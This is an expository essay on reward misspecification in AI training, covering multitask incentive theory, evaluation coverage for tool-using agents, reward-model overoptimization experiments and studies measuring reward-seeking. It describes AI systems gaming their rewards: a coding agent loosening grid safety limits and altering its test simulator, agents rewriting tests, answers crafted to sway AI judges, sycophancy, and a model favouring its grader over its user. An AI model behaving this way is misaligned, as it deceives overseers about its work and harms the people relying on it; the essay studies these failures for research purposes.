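Economists studied the same problem in people long before AI researchers did. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One of their examples is the proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents feared that teachers would neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking and writing to teach what the tests measured.

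Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that rewarding only what can be measured can be worse than offering no reward. In one version of their model, a homeowner hires a builder and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not how much care the builder takes. A job done without any care is worthless. The builder finds both kinds of effort equally tiring. For a fixed wage, he is willing to do a certain amount of work and divide it between speed and care as the homeowner asks. If the homeowner adds a bonus for speed, the builder spends no time on care, because only speed earns him extra. The job is then worthless, so the best contract has no bonus, even though the homeowner values speed and can measure it.

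The result depends on whether the tasks compete. As *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains, tasks are substitutes if effort on one makes effort on the other more costly, and complements if it makes it less costly. Suppose an extra hour on basic skills is worth B₁ to a school, an extra hour on thinking skills is worth B₂, and each extra hour on basic skills leads the teacher to spend d fewer hours on thinking skills. If the tests measure basic skills exactly, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per hour of basic skills reduces to

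B₁ − d · B₂

If an hour spent teaching either basic skills or thinking skills is worth £20 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is £10. If each extra hour on basic skills replaces a full hour on thinking skills, d is 1 and the best bonus is zero. But if teaching basic skills makes thinking skills easier to teach, so that each extra hour leads to another half hour on thinking skills, d is −0.5 and the best bonus rises to £30.

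Leaving out something people value does not always cause gaming, because the omitted attribute may complement a rewarded one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem assumes that lowering an unrewarded attribute always frees resources. This may be false for a coding agent on a long project. If readable code is easier to extend, an agent rewarded only for working features may keep its code readable.

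Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply the economic theory of incomplete contracts to AI. For example, the designer of a self-driving car can easily reward a fast trip, but cooperation with other drivers is harder to reward, so a weaker reward for speed may produce better driving overall. They regard incomplete rewards as normal because designers can't foresee every situation, adding detail takes more engineering work, and nobody knows how to turn some goals into a reward.

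They also point out that people, unlike machines, take account of things their contracts leave out. If a removal worker's contract mentions only boxes and a vase stands in the way, the worker will walk around it, because law, custom and conscience supply the missing terms. The builder on a fixed wage likewise takes care without being paid extra for it. A robot trained only to move boxes will knock the vase over. The harm done by leaving something out of a reward therefore depends heavily on whether the AI system has any comparable concern for what is missing.

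### Coverage as agents gain tools

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to AI agents. An agent divides limited effort among N dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers K of them. The designer gives dimension i a weight wᵢ, and the evaluation gives each dimension it covers a weight rᵢ. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how far the agent follows the evaluation rather than the designer's goals. The agent then acts as if dimension i had weight λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

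The distortion index of a dimension is the agent's weight divided by the designer's. It is λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) for a covered dimension and 1 − λ for an uncovered one. Suppose a medical chatbot should give equal weight to accuracy, user satisfaction and privacy, but its evaluation gives too much weight to satisfaction and leaves out privacy, and λ is 0.5. To turn the index into effort, suppose also that quality is the square root of effort.

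| Dimension | Designer's weight | Evaluation's weight | Distortion index | Share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 24% |
| User satisfaction | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 68% |
| Privacy | 1 | none | 0.5 | 8% |

The best division would be a third each. Wang and Huang use the index to explain sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. Raters may struggle to tell a pleasing wrong answer from an uncomfortable right one, so the reward gives satisfaction too much weight. Wang and Huang suggest calculating the index before releasing a system, since engineers can measure how a reward model responds to each dimension, which employers can't do with most human incentives.

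The index is useful for ranking equally valuable dimensions. But a covered dimension with an index above 1 doesn't always get too much effort, contrary to Wang and Huang's claim, because dimensions compete for the same effort. If the evaluation's weight for accuracy were 1.1, accuracy's index would be 1.05, but it would get 31 percent of the effort, still less than a third.

Their most striking result concerns agents that use tools such as web browsers, databases and code interpreters. They assume that each tool adds at least one dimension of quality (whether the agent uses it correctly) and that a fixed share α of all pairs of tools adds another (whether the output of one is a suitable input for the other). With T tools, the number of dimensions is at least

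T + α · T(T − 1)/2

which grows roughly with the square of T. If the budget for evaluation grows more slowly than that, coverage falls towards zero. For example, let α be 0.5 and suppose that the developers can afford five checks per tool. Ten tools bring about 33 dimensions, which 50 checks can cover. At 17 tools there are 85 dimensions and 85 checks. At 100 tools there are at least 2,575 dimensions and only 500 checks, so coverage is at most 19 percent.

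The calculation is correct, but it assumes that α stays the same as tools are added. Some tools, such as a calendar and an image editor, may never interact. If each tool interacts with only eight others, 100 tools produce 400 interacting pairs and 500 dimensions, which five checks per tool can still cover. Wang and Huang justify their assumption by ruling out the case in which no tools interact, but this does not rule out the cases in between. They accept that the count depends on how an analyst divides up quality, and that effort on covered dimensions may improve related uncovered ones.

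Wang and Huang also reject the suggestion that one reward model could judge an agent's entire work. They argue that a single score covers only one dimension, however complex the model that produces it. But the reward in their own model is a weighted sum that covers K dimensions. One number can respond to many things, as it does to the taxi's time and energy. The agent can't tell from that number which of them changed, which may slow learning, but this limits the feedback rather than what the reward covers.

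Wang and Huang also conclude that gaming grows "without bound" as coverage falls, but their model doesn't support this. In the model, the danger comes from low coverage combined with an agent that cares about little except its evaluation. Suppose there are 100 equally valuable dimensions, the evaluation correctly weights the ones it covers, quality is again the square root of effort, and λ is 0.5. Covering 33 dimensions loses 5.7 percent of the best total quality, but covering only one loses just 0.5 percent, because the agent's own concern for the designer's goals keeps its effort evenly spread across the other 99. If λ is close to 1, the agent has almost no such concern, and the share of the best total quality it achieves approaches √(K/N), or about a tenth when the evaluation covers one dimension out of 100.

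Wang and Huang report no experiments, but they propose one. Researchers could give the same model progressively more tools and measure the quality of its work on dimensions that the evaluation doesn't cover. If that quality fell as tools were added, it would support their account of agents. If it didn't, the likely reasons would be that few of the tools interact, that good work on the covered dimensions carries over to the others, or that the model has learned goals beyond its score.

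## The view that limited data about human preferences cannot withstand strong search

A reward's information about people's preferences comes from sources such as written rules or human comparisons of answers. Even if the designer tries to leave nothing out, these sources contain limited information. A system that searches hard enough may find outcomes that score well only because nothing in the designer's data counted against them. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) calculate how much information a reward would need to prevent this.

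### How many bits a safe reward needs

The model has a designer, an agent and an environment. An outcome is a complete course of events, such as everything that an electricity company's computers record over a year. The true reward gives each outcome a value between −1 and 1. The designer supplies a proxy reward without knowing how the environment works. The agent then learns exactly what each policy leads to and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Both rewards depend only on outcomes, so the results don't cover systems that learn by imitating human actions.

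Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two others that know nothing about the designer's preferences. One also knows nothing about its environment, like a robot that falls over and stays on the floor because its controller is an untrained network. This agent is useless but does little damage. The other understands its environment perfectly and maximizes an arbitrary reward, so it may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants. Any true reward below a safety threshold counts as a catastrophe, and the threshold lies somewhere between the true rewards these two agents earn, so the danger in this model comes from competence.

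The attainability of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over the environments the designer considers possible. Let a be the attainability of the most attainable outcome and v the safety threshold. Let b be a baseline, the average true reward from maximizing a reward chosen without any information, plus half a standard deviation. If the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, a proxy that meets the threshold must carry at least

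(1/a) · KL(v ‖ b)

bits of information about the true reward, where

KL(v ‖ b) = v · log₂(v/b) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − b))

is the KL divergence between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities v and b. With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline of 0.01, this factor is about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an attainability of 0.5, the designer needs to supply about 5 bits. If it has an attainability of one in a million, the designer needs about 2.3 million.

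Each comparison gives at most one bit, so a designer who relied only on comparisons would need at least 2.3 million of them, which would be expensive. But 2.3 million bits fit in a file of less than 300 kilobytes, and the training text of language models contains far more information than that about what people want. The bound becomes prohibitive only if attainability is much lower still.

### Why the bits add up

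Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a toy problem. Each outcome is either safe, with a true reward of 1, or unsafe, with a true reward of 0. Suppose 1 percent of outcomes are safe and each has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. We can picture this as dealing the outcomes at random into a million piles. The environment then picks one pile, and the agent can bring about any outcome in that pile but no others. The proof has four steps:

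1. The agent will choose whichever outcome the proxy ranks highest in the pile it gets. The designer doesn't know which pile that will be, so the top-ranked outcome in every pile matters.
2. Without any information, the top-ranked outcome in a pile is safe 1 percent of the time. Raising this probability to some higher value v takes at least KL(v ‖ 0.01) bits about that pile.
3. Knowing which outcomes are safe in one pile reveals nothing about the others, so the bits for all the piles add up.
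4. The KL divergence curves upwards as v rises, so protecting some piles well and others badly costs at least as much as protecting them all equally. An average safety of 0.5 therefore takes at least a million times KL(0.5 ‖ 0.01).

The million arises only because the designer has to prepare for every pile in advance. A designer who could wait until the environment had determined the pile would need only 2.3 bits. Marklund and colleagues accept that their theorem applies to rewards the designer fixes before the agent learns about its environment, and that an agent which keeps asking questions should need less.

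The main example is a coding agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. Its reward depends on the number of power cuts and whether the code passes simulated tests. Most power cuts are protective shutdowns that start when a sensor reading crosses a limit, so the agent loosens the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. A designer who foresaw either trick could easily penalize it, but there are too many possible tricks to list beforehand.

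### Outcomes that resemble each other

The assumption of independent rewards is implausible, since anyone who knows that a blackout on Monday is bad also knows that a blackout on Tuesday is bad. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, in which outcomes in the same group have the same true reward and different groups have independent rewards. The formula stays the same, except that a is now the agent's chance of landing anywhere in the most attainable group.

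They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes are probably attainable in the same environments. In the extreme case, a group is only as attainable as each of its members. But suppose a group contains 1,000 outcomes that differ only in details nobody cares about, such as the times at which a computer writes its log entries. If each is independently attainable in one environment out of 1,000, the agent can reach at least one of them 63 percent of the time. The bound falls from about 2,300 bits to less than 4. Doing nothing may be an even simpler case. If the agent can always stay idle, and all idle outcomes belong to one group, a is 1 and the bound is 2.3 bits. Such a low bound makes sense, because a designer can get a safe but useless agent by rewarding idleness.

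Marklund and colleagues also suggest that specifying a single outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. However, the KL divergence in their bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of their descriptions. If one outcome in 100 is safe, picking out a safe one takes 6.6 bits, even if describing it in full would take terabytes. The theorem is sound, but nobody has measured the quantities needed to tell whether real tasks require thousands of bits or trillions.

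For a designer with too little information, they propose limiting the search, an answer they call Goldilocks' Law. The agent starts from the best policies that someone could choose without any information, and a penalty on KL divergence limits how far it can move away from them. For any amount of information, however small, some combination of proxy and optimization pressure does better than those starting policies, as long as some of them are truly better than others. The agent gains almost nothing if the pressure is too low and causes a catastrophe if it is too high. The theorem shows that a good amount of pressure exists but gives no way to find it.

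### The gold reward model experiment

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had measured a curve of this shape in language models several years earlier, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied how true reward changes as a model optimizes a learned proxy. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They used 100,000 of this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers to train and test smaller proxy reward models, which had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The gold model could then score any answer at almost no cost.

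They optimized against each proxy in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. The KL divergence from best-of-n sampling is at most about ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that the gain in gold reward closely followed

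d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the proxy. In the first formula, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at the start and β how fast the losses build up. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and disappears completely at twice that distance. For example, if α were 0.8 and β were 0.2, the best choice would be to sample about 150 answers, for a gain of 0.8 standard deviations. Someone who sampled 24 million answers would do no better than with the first answer the model wrote.

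Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still held when they tested it at n = 60,000, which makes it more convincing than a curve fitted after the fact. A larger proxy reward model gave a higher peak, and the coefficients changed smoothly with its size. Training on more comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less, though two sizes are too few to establish a trend. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

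The experiment defines the gold model as the true reward, so it leaves out the errors that arise when human judgements differ from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. Real training could therefore go wrong sooner than their curves suggest.

The same pattern appears with newer kinds of reward. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes models trained on rubrics, which are lists of written criteria for a good answer. In a medical experiment, the gold score on unfamiliar questions peaked at 31.2 percent after about 240 training steps and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising to 72 percent. In a science experiment, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

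### The slow return on more comparisons

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model there is a large collection of possible answers, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each answer is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The designer has M comparisons, picked without knowing the rewards or the prompt, and the policy may have a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that ignores reward. The average gain in true reward is then at most

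σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The M term comes from the limited number of answers in the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt. The data contain no information about answers that were never compared, so choosing one of those yields only an average reward. The policy therefore can't do better than the best of about 2pM random draws, and the best of many draws from a normal distribution rises very slowly as the number of draws grows. The K term reflects how far the policy may shift probability towards good answers, which are rare under the starting policy.

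If all answers suit every prompt (p = 1) and K is large enough not to matter, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations, and a million allow at most 5.4. A thousand times as much data lifts the upper bound by only about 38 percent, and another factor of 1,000 adds about 21 percent more. Using the extra data also takes more search, because K has to reach about 14.5 before the million comparisons become the limit. In best-of-n sampling, that means choosing among more than five million answers. Aouad and colleagues also construct sets of comparisons and proxies that come within a constant factor of the bound, so it is not just a pessimistic estimate.

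The researchers tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, then measured the highest gold reward that best-of-n sampling could reach on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 answers per prompt. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2 percent of the variation in this peak, compared with 80 percent for a curve based on √M and 57 percent for a straight line in M. The pattern held when they added noise that changed a third of the labels.

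This is good evidence that returns diminish sharply, but weaker evidence for the square root. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, at 99.0 percent, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The square root had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. The fitted curves could also start at any level, so the experiment tested their shape and not the 38 percent. Real reward models generalize to answers that nobody compared, which the theory rules out. The proxies must have generalized too, because they improved on new prompts, but the slow growth still appeared.

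### Light and heavy tails

The bound explains why gains level off but not why they turn into losses. In Aouad and colleagues' construction, the proxy scores each answer by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so an answer unlike any in the data gets an average score. Searching harder against such a proxy wastes effort but does no harm. Real reward models also give high scores to some answers unlike any in their data. The harm from searching harder then depends largely on how big these errors can get.

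Suppose a proxy score is the true quality of an answer plus an error, and the two are independent and normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that each extra point of score then raises the answer's expected quality by the same amount. If quality and error have equal variance, an answer that scores 6 points above average is on average 3 points better, and the other 3 points are error. A higher score therefore always means a better answer on average.

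Errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of a large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Under a standard normal distribution, an error above 5 occurs about once in 3.5 million draws. If the probability of exceeding t is instead 1/t³, an error above 100 occurs once in a million draws. A score of 100 could then come from a brilliant answer or a huge error. If huge errors are much more common than brilliant answers, the score is almost no evidence of quality.

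El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, work out several cases in which error is independent of quality. When quality lies between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, average quality rises as selection becomes stricter and then stays level. When the error follows a power law, like the 1/t³ example, average quality rises and then falls back to where it was without selection. For errors of this kind, they roughly estimate that even a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 with the goal shouldn't be used to select fewer than the top 14 percent of options, and that selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. When quality also has a heavy tail, the harm starts much later or doesn't occur.

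They also simulated a recommendation system whose designers underestimate how strongly past recommendations shape a user's tastes. Across 100,000 versions of the system, predicted and actual satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. Yet the version with the highest predicted satisfaction, about 61,000, had an actual satisfaction of 986, while the highest actual satisfaction of any version was more than 56,000.

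*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends this reasoning to language models. If quality has no upper limit and is independent of the error, and both have light tails, weakening the penalty on KL divergence lets quality rise without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, some policies can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward while barely differing from the original model and being no better than it. In the 1/t³ example, a score above 1,000 normally occurs once in a billion answers. A policy that produces such a score once in a thousand answers raises its average score by about 1.5, but its KL divergence is only about 0.013, too small for a KL penalty to prevent the change. With normally distributed scores, producing scores above 1,000 that often would require a KL divergence of about 500.

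Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, based on language models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found score distributions broadly consistent with light tails. They also searched directly for text that the larger model would overrate. The highest-scoring text they found scored 2.2, compared with an average of 0.3, and a language model would almost never write it. They could not search all possible texts, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove light-tailed errors. Still, if these models are typical, heavy tails don't explain why gold reward fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

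### Errors that depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues suspect that the explanation lies in the assumption of independence. They give an example in which quality follows a standard normal distribution and the reward model is exactly right about very good and very bad answers. For middling ones, with a quality between −1 and 1, it makes a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. If we keep only answers that score above 1, their average quality is about 0.74. If we keep only those that score above 3, it drops to about 0.34, because most of them are middling answers with lucky errors. With even stricter selection it slowly recovers, but it can never exceed 1. (Kwa and colleagues put this final value at 0, but it is 1, since the best of the middling answers need the least luck.)

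Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, apply a similar idea to problems with right and wrong answers. Suppose the scores of correct answers are normally distributed with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and those of wrong answers have mean 0 but a standard deviation of 1.5. In a small sample, the top score usually belongs to a correct answer, because correct answers score higher on average. In a very large sample it usually belongs to a wrong one, because wrong answers vary more. If the means differ by m and the standard deviations by s, the highest wrong score catches up with the highest correct one at roughly

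n = exp(m² / (2s²))

which is about 3,000 samples in this example. If the standard deviation for wrong answers were 2, it would be only about 7. So the reward model can be right on average, and its errors can have light tails, and best-of-n sampling will still eventually choose wrong answers almost every time.

When a proxy's error depends on quality, the shape of the error's tail can be a misleading guide. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) constructs a case in which worse options tend to have larger errors. Selecting for the proxy then drives quality towards its minimum, and does so faster when the error has a lighter tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that with this kind of dependence the loss can be unlimited, even when the error averages zero and varies by the same amount at every level of quality. A designer would need to know which answers a reward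 model overrates, as well as how often it makes large errors.

### How reward models come to overrate unfamiliar answers

Suppose the true reward is the number of useful facts in an answer, and every answer in the training data has one useful fact per 100 words. A reward model that gives half a point per fact and half a point per 100 words then predicts every comparison correctly. It gives a 300-word answer with three facts the correct score of 3, but it also gives a 10,000-word answer with no facts a score of 50. The training data could not have revealed this mistake, because length and the number of facts always increased together. The error grows as the policy adds more words without facts.

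More inputs leave more room for mistakes of this kind. If a reward model computes a weighted sum of 4,000 features, 1,000 comparisons can determine at most 1,000 independent combinations of the weights. The other 3,000 or more depend on how training started and on which solutions the training method tends to find. These undetermined combinations make no difference to the scores of answers that resemble the data, but they can make a large difference to the scores of others. Adding reward inputs without adding enough data can therefore be harmful in itself. A thermometer, which has a single input, leaves far less room for such mistakes. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that many more predictors fit a finite sample than are correct everywhere. They mention an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leaves and could fail when an insect appeared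 against another background.

Reward models for text make the same kind of mistake. Gao and colleagues report that optimized policies in related experiments wrote very long answers even when short ones would have been better. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies.

Optimization then makes these errors matter more. A reward model may underrate as many unfamiliar answers as it overrates, but the policy learns to produce only the overrated ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, explains that a reward model can be accurate on average over the comparisons people made and still fail, because the trained policy writes answers that were rare or absent in those comparisons. A high score on held-out comparisons therefore gives little reassurance,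 since they usually come from the same source as the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, adds that stronger optimization takes the policy further from the answers that people labelled, so the answers the reward model has to judge keep changing.

Distance from the data is probably not the whole explanation. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports an experiment with several reward models in which policies trained under stronger restraints gave answers closer to the reward models' training data, yet the reward models' uncertainty about those answers rose. The paper suggests this happened because the answers became less varied and clustered in a region where the reward models disagreed. Uncertainty is not the same as error, but the result suggests that a policy can stay near familiar answers and still reach a region where its reward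 model is unreliable.

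## The view that large networks can satisfy the same reward in many ways

A reward model can misjudge unfamiliar answers because many different scoring rules fit the same comparisons. Similarly, the policy trained on its scores can earn the same reward through many different internal computations, because the reward depends only on what the policy does. On this view, that freedom makes large networks hard to control with one number, and problems can arise even if the reward is right about everything that happens in training.

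### Right behaviour for the wrong reasons

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, recall two well-known cases. Langosco and colleagues (2022) described an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. Zech and colleagues (2018) described a pneumonia-diagnosis network that had learned to recognize which hospital took an X-ray. Researchers call the coin agent's failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that a system keeps its skills in a new situation but applies them to the wrong goal. The X-ray network learned from labelled images, not rewards, so the underlying problem isn't specific to reward numbers.

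Even a model with two weights can earn the same reward in many ways. Suppose an agent with weights a and b runs right whenever a·c + b·s is positive, and left otherwise. The input c is 1 if the coin is to the right and −1 if it is to the left. The input s shows that the level continues to the right, and it is always 2 because scenery takes up more of the screen than a coin does. In training c is always 1, so every pair of weights for which a + 2b is positive earns the full reward. Ordinary gradient training that starts from zero changes each weight in proportion to its input, so b ends up twice as large as a. With a = 1 and b = 2, the coin contributes 1 to the sum and the scenery contributes 4. If the coin is then moved to the left, the sum is −1 + 4 = 3, and the agent still runs right.

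The coin agent isn't gaming its reward, because it misses the coin in the new level and earns nothing. Moving the coin in some of the training levels would also let agents that look for it earn more reward than agents that don't. Representational freedom leads to gaming when the strategy a network happens to learn keeps earning reward even in cases where it doesn't do what the designer wanted.

### Which strategy training selects

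When several strategies earn the same reward, the one that the model already favours tends to win. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) borrows from population genetics to describe this. One batch of training strengthens a behaviour by an amount proportional to

p · A

where p is the share of attempts that show the behaviour and A is its advantage, meaning how far its average reward lies above the average for all attempts. (The strengthening applies to the logarithm of the behaviour's weight in the model's choices.)

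Suppose a model answers one kind of maths problem correctly on 30 percent of attempts by recognizing the type and filling in the usual answer, and on 10 percent by working through the steps. It fails on the rest. Both methods earn a reward of 1, so they have the same advantage, but the shortcut is boosted three times as much because the model uses it three times as often. If we follow the formula until failures fall to 1 percent, the shortcut accounts for 95 percent of attempts and working through the steps for 4 percent. The ratio between them has grown from 3 to 24, although both methods always earned the same reward. *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes this "rich-get-richer" effect and applies it to any aspect of behaviour that doesn't affect the reward.

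If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of attempts and earns g standard deviations more reward than its alternatives, its log-odds rise at a rate proportional to g · p(1 − p). The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half of all attempts show the behaviour but only about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, so the rarer behaviour at first spreads about 25 times more slowly for the same advantage. The model's developers found that they could predict how behaviours would change during reinforcement learning more accurately by using both starting frequency and advantage.

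A behaviour can also spread without raising reward itself, if it tends to occur alongside something that does. Suppose half of a model's answers begin by restating the question, and these are right 80 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the others. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward, the share that restate the question rises from a half to two thirds, even if restating it has no effect on accuracy. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calculates such changes with the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which adds the covariance between a trait and reward, as in this example, to any change in the trait itself for a given answer.

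In one experiment, researchers trained a language model on school maths problems, rewarding only correct answers, and tracked features in its twelfth layer. They trained only the later layers, so the same text always produced the same features and only the covariance could affect the features' average strength. The equation accurately predicted how this average changed over 20 training steps. Rewarding only correct answers can therefore shift many internal features, in directions that depend on what the correct answers happened to have in common.

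### The Proxy Compression Hypothesis

Wang and colleagues combine this freedom with the incomplete rewards of earlier sections in what they call the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. Let z stand for everything about an answer that matters to people, such as its truthfulness, tone and safety. For a prompt x and an answer y, the evaluator's score is

e(x, y) = C(z; x, y)

where C is a compression that discards part of the information in z. All the answers with the same score form an equivalence class. For example, a valid proof and an invented argument with the same conclusion are in one class if the evaluator checks only the conclusion.

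The hypothesis is that three forces together produce gaming. Compression puts good and bad answers in the same class. Optimization then amplifies the problem by pushing the policy towards whichever high-scoring answers are cheapest to produce. And when developers keep adapting the evaluator and the policy to each other, both may settle on a shared blind spot instead of removing it, which Wang and colleagues call co-adaptation. They sort the results into four levels, according to what the policy exploits:

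- Feature level: the policy exaggerates a surface trait that raters tend to like. For example, it pads its answers because longer ones usually score higher.
- Representation level: the policy takes a shortcut that the evaluator can't distinguish from real work, such as guessing an answer from a hint in the prompt and inventing a derivation for it.
- Evaluator level: the policy exploits the judge, for instance by including text in its answer that makes an AI judge give it a high score.
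- Environment level: the policy changes the surroundings on which the score depends. A coding agent may rewrite a test so that it always passes.

Representational freedom matters most at the second level, where two different computations produce the same text. Because the outputs are the same, researchers have to intervene in the network to tell the computations apart. Wang and colleagues describe a method by Tutek and colleagues that erases the information in one reasoning step from a model's parameters and then asks the question again. If the answer changes, the model was using that step; otherwise, the written step played no part in producing the answer. Tutek and colleagues applied the method to four language models and found both written reasoning that the models used and written reasoning that they didn't.

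Compressing feedback into a single number can also hide the reason for a low score. Parris (2026), in *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity*, suggests that this makes models overconfident. A rater may mark an answer down because it is false or because it expresses uncertainty, and a policy that receives only the number may learn to hide its uncertainty. Parris offers this as a hypothesis and reports no experiments.

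The Proxy Compression Hypothesis is a framework in a survey by Wang and colleagues. They call gaming "the inevitable consequence" of optimization with limited information, but they don't prove it. Compression alone can't be the cause, because the true reward also gives many answers the same score when they are equally good. Giving answers the same score does harm only if their true values are very different, and the number of discarded dimensions doesn't determine how different they are.

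The size of a class also depends on how many cases the evaluator checks. A model that guesses among four options gets one question right a quarter of the time, but ten in a row only about once in a million attempts. With enough questions, a checker that looks only at answers can therefore tell guessing from understanding, but it can't detect a shortcut that works on every training question, however many there are.

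Co-adaptation does not always make things worse. Wang and colleagues cite Wolf and colleagues, who found that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slowed the divergence between proxy and true reward, although each round helped less than the one before.

### Does reward become the goal?

Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a system trained on reward need not come to pursue reward, contrary to what many discussions of gaming assume. In Turner's account, reward is more like a training schedule than a description of a goal, because it strengthens whatever computations led up to it. If a robot receives a reward each time it puts rubbish away, training strengthens the parts of its network used to recognize rubbish and carry it to the bin. The network doesn't have to represent the reward for this to happen. The coin agent fits this account because it ran past the coin, pursuing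 neither the designer's goal nor its own reward. Some people add that humans also learn from something like reward but mostly don't seek it for its own sake. This is weaker support, because much else shapes human brains.

Højmark and colleagues accept that a model can earn high rewards without any concept of reward. They ask how often models nevertheless do what they believe will earn reward from the grader, the automated process that scores their work. They call this reward-seeking and distinguish it from reward hacking. A model that has learned to skip difficult tests may do so out of habit, whereas a reward-seeking model would stop if skipping tests no longer earned reward. A model that follows the grader and one that follows the developer act identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, so the two usually can't be told apart.

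Reward-seeking is occasionally easy to see. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, a user asks a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of data in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. In its written reasoning, the model chooses to satisfy the grader, and it answers 4. But a model may also treat such a hint as a test and respond to the test instead of the reward, so hints in the prompt are a poor way to measure reward-seeking.

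The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs through training. They generated thousands of fictional news articles, memos and papers. In one version, OpenAI's grader prefers a compact way of building lists in the Python programming language, called a comprehension, while OpenAI's leadership prefers ordinary loops. In the other version the preferences are swapped. They trained one copy of a model on each version, gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated

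grader gap = share of comprehensions if the grader prefers them − share if the grader prefers loops

A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 100 percentage points, one that always followed the leadership would have a gap of −100, and one that ignored both would have a gap of 0.

The documents had to set two authorities against each other. In early trials they described only one authority's wishes, and a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favoured comprehensions, inferred that the leadership would support the law, and used comprehensions. With opposed authorities, the method correctly identified whom three specially trained models were trying to please on short Python tasks. On three other sets of tasks, however, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues think this model had learned its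 role poorly. That is plausible, since the original model already favoured the grader, but the result leaves some doubt about how well the method measures absolute levels of reward-seeking.

Changes in the gap during training are more informative. The researchers applied the method to four checkpoints (saved stages) of a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three choices of coding style, every pairing of four authorities (the grader, users, leadership and a fictional European law), and both directions of preference. The tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, grew from the early checkpoints to the late ones. Preferences between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints were not simply more easily influenced by documents. The increase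 was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks, but smaller and less certain on the other two.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but couldn't complete its task without that tool. The documents stated either that the grader rewards finishing the task and the leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

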